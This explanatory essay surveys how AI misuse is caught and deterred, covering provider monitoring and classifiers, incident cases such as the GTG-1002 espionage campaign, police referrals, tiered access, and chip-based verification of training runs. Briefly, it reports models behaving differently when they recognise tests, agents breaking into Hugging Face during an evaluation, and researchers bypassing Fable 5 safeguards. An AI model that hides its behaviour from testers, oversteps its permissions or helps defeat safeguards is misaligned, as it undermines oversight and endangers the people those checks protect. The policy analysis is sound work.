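Testers can only measure what a model can do with the tools they give it, and users later give it others. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who connected Claude mostly to ordinary security programs that anyone can download, and put their own effort into making the parts work together. A test of Claude alone would have missed much of what the combination could do.

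Customers can also change the model itself, since many companies offer fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which fine-tuning that cost less than a dollar weakened the safeguards of a commercial OpenAI model. Test results for the original model therefore do not reliably predict how the altered one will behave.

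Users also find new purposes for models. Since its report of November 2025, Anthropic has identified people using Claude to write software for missiles, armed drones and other conventional weapons, and it has added filters for such work. One group in northern Yemen ran several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to develop guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket and returned within hours to ask Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic could learn of the group's work only by monitoring how people used the model.

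Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the most capable models often run inside companies before they are released, or without ever being released. Testing these models just before release is too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a dishonest employee or a spy could misuse a model before its release.

Tests can also mislead, since some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Testers may disagree too. For example, Bello reports that researchers at Fudan University concluded in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" on copying themselves, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had.

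Developers also decide what counts as a dangerous result. According to Bello, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that a new model met the wording of its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "under a very literal reading". The company said the model did not reach the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture, and it rewrote the threshold in May. Rewriting a badly worded rule can be reasonable, but when one company runs the test, interprets the result and changes the rule, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has corrected the rule or weakened it.

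Release tests are still worth doing because they can stop a dangerous model before anyone gets hurt, whereas monitoring often helps only once an attack is under way.

### How a developer watches for misuse

Monitoring starts when someone opens an account. A provider may ask only for an email address and a payment card, or it may verify the customer's identity through know-your-customer checks. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return, and they give investigators a name. They work less well when the account holder is not the person using the model. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals used a stolen access key to run attacks for about three weeks. An identity check on the key's rightful owner would have found nothing suspicious.

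Automated classifiers screen requests and answers during the conversation and can block them. Dangerous requests often resemble harmless ones, so developers add a safety margin by also blocking some requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company does this deliberately and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Honest users whose requests are blocked get a somewhat worse answer, but this is more useful to them than a refusal.

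A classifier often can't detect misuse by looking at requests one at a time, so providers look for patterns across an account, such as the volume and speed of requests or links to accounts they have banned. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but its safeguards worked less consistently when no single request made the malicious purpose clear.

A company has to keep records to find such patterns. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps data from Fable users for 30 days, although this policy puts it at a real disadvantage with customers. Privacy is a serious objection to keeping more data.

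People then review the cases that software cannot settle, and some of these are hard even for experts. One researcher used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, and told it to keep the descriptions vague in official progress reports. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The company concluded that no classifier can reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities.

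Anthropic says it used both automated safeguards and investigators to find the 832 accounts in its study of malicious cyber activity. If reviewers find misuse, a company can close the account. This stops the customer only until they get another, so companies also warn other developers, likely victims and the police.

Monitoring a user's other requests can reveal more than the blocked request alone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the person also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which led OpenAI to infer a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent.

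### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had misled Claude about who they were, which at first kept them from attracting attention, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several every second, faster than a person could work.

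By then the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, extracting a database took two to six hours of work by Claude and only 5 to 20 minutes by a human operator.

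Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

Monitoring probably prevented some intrusions, but it came too late to prevent others. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to victims' networks. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove a back door from a victim's computer, so warning the victims may have done more good than the bans.

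Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so they had to check its results. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, and monitors will then have less time to respond.

These details come from Anthropic, which could see only the part of the operation that used Claude. Still, the case is good evidence for continuous monitoring. The group used abilities that security staff also need, so a test before release could have shown that Claude had them, but not who would abuse them.

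### A virology platform that came back

A case from May 2026 shows what can happen after a ban. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but a military institute was to do the work.

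Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, helped take down the networks behind them, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The platform then used models with weaker safeguards for biology questions that Claude would refuse, and the chikungunya research continued.

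The scientists may not have intended any harm, but a weapons programme could use the same route. The classifier worked as intended on the requests it received, but it could not control the answers a competitor's model would give. Warning other developers helps only if they also block the dangerous work.

Another researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, stayed after classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked the riskiest work, and spent weeks using the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help. Screening can therefore reduce the help someone gets even when it does not make them leave.

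### When to tell the police

A company that suspects a user may kill someone has to decide how much evidence justifies calling the police. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada, and the company closed the account after human reviewers examined it. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company did not alert the police because reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning (O'Leary, 2026).

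On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, DW reports. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users had missed a second account, which the company discovered only after the killer's name became public.

The software had detected the user eight months before the attack, so earlier detection was not the main problem. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that some employees wanted to alert the police but leaders decided against it. OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, and its lawyers argued for more privacy. Their argument had some merit, since Mint also describes a Texas teenager who role-played school shootings in detail and whom OpenAI did not report. As far as the employees know, he has not attacked anyone.

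OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and O'Leary says it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that number. At that rate it would make about 800 a year, at least 27 times the earlier figure in Mint. The increase shows that OpenAI is more willing to refer users to the police, but not how many referrals prevented violence.

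At least one referral led to a conviction. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, which informed the local police. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. His lawyer said he owned no guns, and nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan.

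### Why most flags are wrong

Even very accurate screening will mostly flag innocent people if the crime is rare enough. Suppose a service has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning mass harm, and its automated screening catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 planners and about a million innocent users, so only about one flagged user in 10,000 would be a planner.

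A second review that is equally accurate and makes its errors independently would still flag about 98 of the 99 planners (99%) and about 1,000 of the million innocent users (0.1%).

| Stage | Planners still under suspicion | Innocent users still under suspicion | Chance that a suspect is a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 100 | About 1 billion | 0.00001% |
| After automated screening | 99 | About 1 million | 0.01% |
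| After a second review | 98 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| After a third review | 97 | About 1 | 99% |

A company that called the police after the second review would send them to about ten innocent people for every planner, so it should match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one automated flag, it might block the request and look more closely, but it shouldn't close the account. After a second review, it could suspend the account and offer a quick appeal. It should usually have further evidence before it calls the police, except when a threat seems immediate and people could die if it waits.

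The workload is large but not impossible. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the million flags, the second review would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 93 people. If the screening produced a million new false flags every month, the company would need more than 1,100 people.

The assumption that the two reviews are independent matters even more than the workload. Both the software and the human reviewer may wrongly flag a novelist writing about a massacre, because both read the same words. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people bring up violence in fictional, historical and political conversations as well as dangerous ones. If the second review wrongly kept 10% of the innocent users instead of 0.1%, about 100,000 would remain under suspicion. Reviewers therefore need different information, such as the account's history or signs that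 the user has tried to buy materials, because rereading the same conversation adds much less.

Screening is also unlikely to catch 99% of people who are trying to hide. If each round caught half of the planners it screened, two rounds would find only 25 of the 100. Even in the original example, two planners escape, and one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

For innocent users, the false alarm rate matters far more than a slightly better catch rate. Cutting it to 0.01% would spare 900,000 people the initial suspicion, while raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would find one more planner.

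### Tiered access and the June 2026 shutdown

Developers can also make flags more reliable by giving fewer people access to dangerous abilities. Suppose only 10,000 vetted customers can use a model's full hacking abilities, and ten of them are criminals the vetting missed. The same screening would flag about ten criminals and ten innocent customers, so half the flags would be right.

Anthropic tried this kind of tiered access with two versions of the same model, released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive programme. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains that both programmes combine identity checks with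 monitoring and the power to withdraw access.

Tiered access helps honest defenders get useful answers that a model would otherwise withhold as a precaution. But each company decides whom to trust and when to suspend access, and a criminal may steal a trusted customer's account. Close monitoring is therefore still necessary after the identity check.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

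The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor because it found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same code. The government had given no details of its concerns in its letter, so outsiders have mostly Anthropic's account of the danger.

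The US government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

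If Anthropic had already known its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that identify users' nationalities. Companies would have to collect this information in advance, because they can't check millions of passports at short notice.

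Nationality is a poor guide to intent, however. The order cut off foreign security staff defending hospitals, but it would not have stopped a criminal with an American passport or a foreign spy using an American's account. Knowing what organisation a customer works for and why it needs the model is usually more helpful for preventing misuse.

The episode also showed that companies and governments had not agreed on when a weakness justifies a shutdown. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every bypass, and it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating bypasses. The draft considers how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of harmful task it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The scale would not settle every dispute, but it would help companies and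 governments discuss how serious a bypass is, not just whether one exists.

### Reporting incidents and embedding evaluators

A company's monitoring protects other people better if it has to share what it finds. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, which supervises those models. A voluntary code of practice gives deadlines for a first report:

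- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

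The laws focus on severe harm, so they leave out much of what threat investigators find. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, which include a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. GTG-1002 would probably not have qualified, even though other developers had good reason to want to know about it. A lower threshold would produce more warnings but could overwhelm officials with minor cases. One sensible solution would be to require urgent reports of severe incidents and regular summaries of the rest.

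Incident reports also come after something has gone wrong. Biometric Update describes a proposal by Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University, for developers to notify a regulator confidentially when a model has serious cyber abilities that people could foreseeably exploit. The developer would then assess the risk and decide who should have access. The notice would let the regulator prepare before the first attack.

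Embedded evaluators could check on developers even earlier. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised the same.

Evaluators inside a company could examine internal models and notice if managers quietly changed a threshold. They could also check the company's misuse monitoring by reviewing a random sample of accounts, including those the software had not flagged. Without such a sample, the company cannot estimate how much abuse it missed.

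These pledges are voluntary, and evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. Fusco would require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidential any details that could help attackers. Letting a regulator choose the evaluators or hear from them directly would also help. Evaluators would still watch the company more than its customers, so they could improve misuse monitoring but not replace it.

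### Open-weight models

None of these checks works when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, and they can also remove the model's safeguards. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and consumer hardware can run many of the smaller ones.

EU law only partly covers these users. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that weakening a model's safeguards takes too little computing power to count as significant.

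Governments can use local models too. Anthropic found that a consultant in Mali had used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, which interrupted further design work, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban left it in place.

Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative can reduce safety by pushing people to use AI where nobody monitors them. His evidence includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase total misuse. Someone who leaves a monitored service may have to accept a weaker model, and some would-be attackers will give up.

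Suppose that 40 of the 100 planners in the earlier example switch to downloaded models. Two rounds of review can now find at most about 59 planners instead of 98, and the 40 who left may well be the most careful. Monitoring is still useful for the other 60, but spending more on more accurate screening would do little to close the gap, because even perfect screening would find only those 60.

How much the gap in monitoring matters depends on what a downloaded model can do. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, so most use of a new ability can be monitored for that long while defenders prepare. Software companies can use the time to find and fix many of the flaws that the new model could exploit. Defences against a new pathogen take longer, since vaccine developers may not know what to prepare for and health services cannot expand in a few months.

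## Monitoring chips and training runs

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. If governments knew where those chips were and what they were computing, they could stop a dangerous model before anyone released or stole it. This matters because nobody can monitor a model that runs on its user's own computer.

Chips are easier to track than software because people can't copy them and few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that relies on this. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest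 circuits.

Most of the chips are also in two countries. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters and China about 15%, so inspectors with access to both could cover roughly 90% of that capacity.

### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are doing what their owner claims and that nobody is hiding a large number of other chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon the main methods could be ready if governments really wanted them.

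| Method | What it can detect | What the inspector learns | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sales and transfers that leave chips unaccounted for | Who owns how many chips, and where | Under a year |
| Inspection of data centres | Missing or undeclared chips | The hardware and layout of the site | Under a year |
| Re-running declared work | A training run disguised as something else | Ideally, only whether the work matches the declaration | Once there is a data centre that both sides trust |
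| Slow links between groups of chips | Nothing directly, but large training runs become impractical | How the owner has wired the network | Soon, with small changes to existing equipment |
| Location signals from chips | Chips that have moved | Roughly where each chip is | Two to four years |
| Satellites | Large data centres and their power supply | The size and position of the site | Already available |
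| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that someone knows about | Whatever the person reveals | Already available |

Owners could make false entries in a register, so inspectors would visit, count the chips and check a random sample of their identification numbers. Cameras and searches at the exits would stop anyone from moving chips out between visits. These measures would show inspectors where the chips are but not what they are computing.

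Inspectors could use "compute accounting" to check that a data centre has not carried out a forbidden training run. The owner declares every job its chips have run, and inspectors verify enough of them to show that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden run. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard unit, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to verify more than 90% of its work to rule out a run of that size. With 100,000 chips, they would have to verify more than 99%.

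One way to verify a job is to rerun part of it in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether the results match. In principle, the data centre would report only yes or no. But the developer would have to send its code and data there, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that rivals could easily agree on a site that neither could spy on.

Inspectors could restrict training without seeing any code by limiting the links between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little data. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve ordinary users. However, the slow links might also block harmless work with images and video, and developers may find training methods that need less communication.

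Measuring the chips' electricity use would be even less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily fool this check, for instance by accepting 20% slower training to make it look like ordinary use.

Chips could also report their location. A server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away. But anyone who extracts the key can fake the reply, and existing chips may not protect the key well enough against a determined state. Engineers could instead seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small security processor that monitors the chip's work. Scher and Thiergart expect such a device to take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

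Finding undeclared chips is harder. Satellites can detect a big data centre from its substations and waste heat, but they can't easily show whether the computers inside are running AI. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought searching for secret data centres might work if it only had to find those with more than 50,000 AI chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues thought intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000. But 10,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three days, so satellites are mainly useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

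### Six layers of verification

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six of them:

1. Security features built into the chips record what they do.
2. Network taps on the cables copy the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors measure things like electricity use, and inspectors check whether the declared jobs account for the total.
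4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies gather information in their own ways.

They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If a secret project had an independent 50% chance of getting past each layer, its chance of getting past all six would be 1 in 64. But only the last three layers are available now, and its chance of getting past those would be 1 in 8.

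Even one in eight is probably too optimistic, because the layers that depend on people tend to fail together. A small, loyal team that lies well in interviews is also unlikely to include a whistleblower. Similarly, a state that has managed to tamper with the chips might tamper with the network taps too. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three technical layers until engineers solve many problems, such as how to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

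### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to use many of these methods to stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their main fear is that humans would lose control of such a system, but they argue that a halt would also reduce misuse. The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run of up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
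| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |

The limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models.

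A Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip register, review planned training runs and maintain a list of permitted training techniques. It would answer to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

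A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to disclose its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries would have 120 days to move every larger group of chips into declared facilities. That deadline looks unrealistic, since finding all the groups of 16 to 100 chips would take two years, according to the draft's appendix.

The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort through their intelligence agencies, because neither is likely to trust the other or an international body. The technical body would give both countries everything it learned. This duplication is sensible, but the draft undermines it by requiring the whole council to agree to any surprise inspection, so either country could veto an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory.

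Vetoing an inspection would look suspicious, and the other country could respond with measures that, in the draft, range from sanctions to cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A country whose request was vetoed would therefore have few options between complaining and a dangerous confrontation. It would be better to let each country demand a few inspections that the other could not refuse.

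Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging the locations of data centres and announcing large training runs in advance.

### Why a fixed threshold gets weaker

The limits of 10²⁴ operations and 16 chips are meant to work together. A banned run should take so long on an unmonitored group of chips that nobody would attempt it. The time a run takes is

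number of operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

A training run of 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 H100s 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about a month. It would take 16 chips about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate two years for 16 chips because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and better use of each chip.

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, after three years a model of the same ability needs 1/27 as many operations.

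| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time to train an equally capable model three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 15 minutes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 26 hours |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 11 days |
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days |

After three years, someone with an unmonitored group of 16 chips could train a model in about two months that once would have taken five years. The run would use about 3.7 × 10²² operations, far below the level at which training is banned. To keep the same models out of reach, the technical body would have to lower the training threshold to that level and the chip limit from 16 H100s to less than one. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

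How fast this happens is uncertain. The factor of three comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8. After three years, the 16 chips would need 12 days at the fast end and about ten months at the slow end. The data end in 2023, before models trained to reason at length appeared. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone gave a 7.2-fold improvement, about two years' worth at the usual rate.

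Any rule with a fixed compute threshold will miss increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take only 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. The European Commission can change the threshold, but lowering it would make the rule apply to many more developers.

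MIRI proposes banning research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and training across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Progress would probably slow considerably if those companies stopped funding this research. But a few people with a good idea and ordinary computers could still make a breakthrough, and inspectors would have great trouble finding them. The ban would also stop much research unrelated to weapons or superintelligence.

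### How much this helps against misuse

Monitoring chips can limit who builds dangerous models. Under monitoring, a careless company could not secretly train a model that helps people make pathogens and then publish its weights. Inspectors could also enforce rules about what happens after training. Baker and colleagues, for example, suggest requiring developers to test how much a new model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed an unmanageable risk, the developer could not deploy the model widely until it had fixed the problem. Verification would confirm that the released model was the one the developer had tested.

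This protection is mostly indirect, because few people who misuse AI train a frontier model themselves. The hackers and fraudsters Anthropic caught used models someone else had trained. An agreement that froze training today would leave them with the same models.

Those models can run on very little hardware. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train as the draft's ban would allow. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Someone could therefore use unmonitored chips to run a model even though the ban would make it illegal to train. Removing the model's safeguards wouldn't attract attention either, because that takes very little further training.

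Thresholds based on computing power also miss small, specialised models. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had modified a drug-discovery model to search for poisons. In less than six hours on an ordinary server, it generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. The scientists did not make any of the molecules, which would have been much harder than designing them. A model like this would fall far below the thresholds in MIRI's draft, which explicitly encourages AI research on drug discovery.

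Scher and colleagues acknowledge that training a new AI is much easier to detect than using an existing one for something dangerous. Inspectors could see that a data centre was answering users' questions, but not what the questions were. Limits on hardware can restrict the scale of an attack, because a criminal with 16 chips can run far fewer AI agents than one with 10,000, but they would not affect an attack that needs only one good answer from an AI.

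The draft would also do little to stop governments from misusing AI against their own people. They could keep running existing models for surveillance in approved data centres, and the draft allows less intrusive checks on sites sensitive for national security. The two countries with vetoes would be the hardest to restrain.

### Trade secrets, smuggled chips and distillation

Developers may object that inspectors would steal their secrets. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would have inspectors look at code and data under supervision and bar them from taking any storage devices away. But the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so an American company could reasonably worry that its training methods would reach a Chinese competitor.

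The list of permitted techniques reduces the danger somewhat, because a company that can use only known methods has fewer secrets to lose, though its data would still be valuable. Slow links between chips would protect the company better, since inspectors can check them without seeing code or data. Re-running work could also protect the company if the trusted data centre reported only yes or no, much as American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions without learning how the warheads worked. An agreement that covered only a few very large training runs would also expose fewer companies than MIRI's would.

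Chips that have already left their owners' control are harder to deal with. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in six days. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even if the authorities recovered 99% of 100,000 chips, someone who gathered the remaining 1,000 could finish the same run in a month.

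Governments could buy chips back, offer rewards for information and trace sales records. Most AI chips are in a few large facilities, so inspectors could cover them quickly. Smuggled chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years. But if training keeps getting three times as efficient each year, a hidden stock could lose two thirds of its chips every year and still be enough to train equally capable models. Waiting for old chips to fail therefore works only if progress in training methods slows.

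Distillation lets a developer get around the thresholds without hiding any chips. The developer has a strong model answer many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of answers therefore takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations (6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹). That is about a sixtieth of the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval, and 16 chips would finish in about seven hours.

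The smaller model usually remains weaker than the one it learned from, so a limit on the strongest models also restricts what others can distil from them. The smaller model also learns little about making weapons if the stronger one refuses to discuss them, although an open-weight model without its safeguards would not refuse. When the stronger model runs on a company's servers, the company has a good chance of noticing the copying, because 4 billion tokens amounts to a million answers of 4,000 tokens each. Someone copying the model could spread those requests over thousands of accounts, so the company would need to recognise that the accounts belong together.

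## How much surveillance misuse prevention can justify

Neither chip inspectors nor AI companies can see what someone does with a small model on a private computer. To close that gap, governments would have to monitor people as well as data centres. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that they might one day need to monitor everyone. The paper concerns technology in general, and several of its realistic examples involve biology. AGI is relevant because it could both help someone find or use a terrible weapon and carry out the surveillance.

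### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom starts with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. Szilard could not warn other physicists without spreading the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the students it sent home would wonder why, and some would work it out. Nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world. People would soon destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people flee the cities, and the state hunts for forbidden materials with informers, police raids and executions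 on the spot.

The general argument has four premises.

1. If technology keeps developing, it may give individuals or small groups an easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, some would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. Deterrence and ordinary policing would not stop them all.
4. The attacks that got through would devastate civilisation, which Bostrom defines as killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

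If all four are true, civilisation needs police who can stop almost every attempt before it happens. It also needs global governance strong enough to make every state take part, since a pandemic could start in the one country that refused to watch its citizens.

Bostrom imagines a form of such policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted sound and video to a computer system. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Governments couldn't build it in the few days after someone published a dangerous recipe, so he considers building it early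 and leaving it mostly switched off, though he admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh this reason, and does not claim that governments should build the surveillance system he describes. Critics sometimes miss this. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online critique, pointed out that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance.

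### Whether such a weapon is likely, and who would use it

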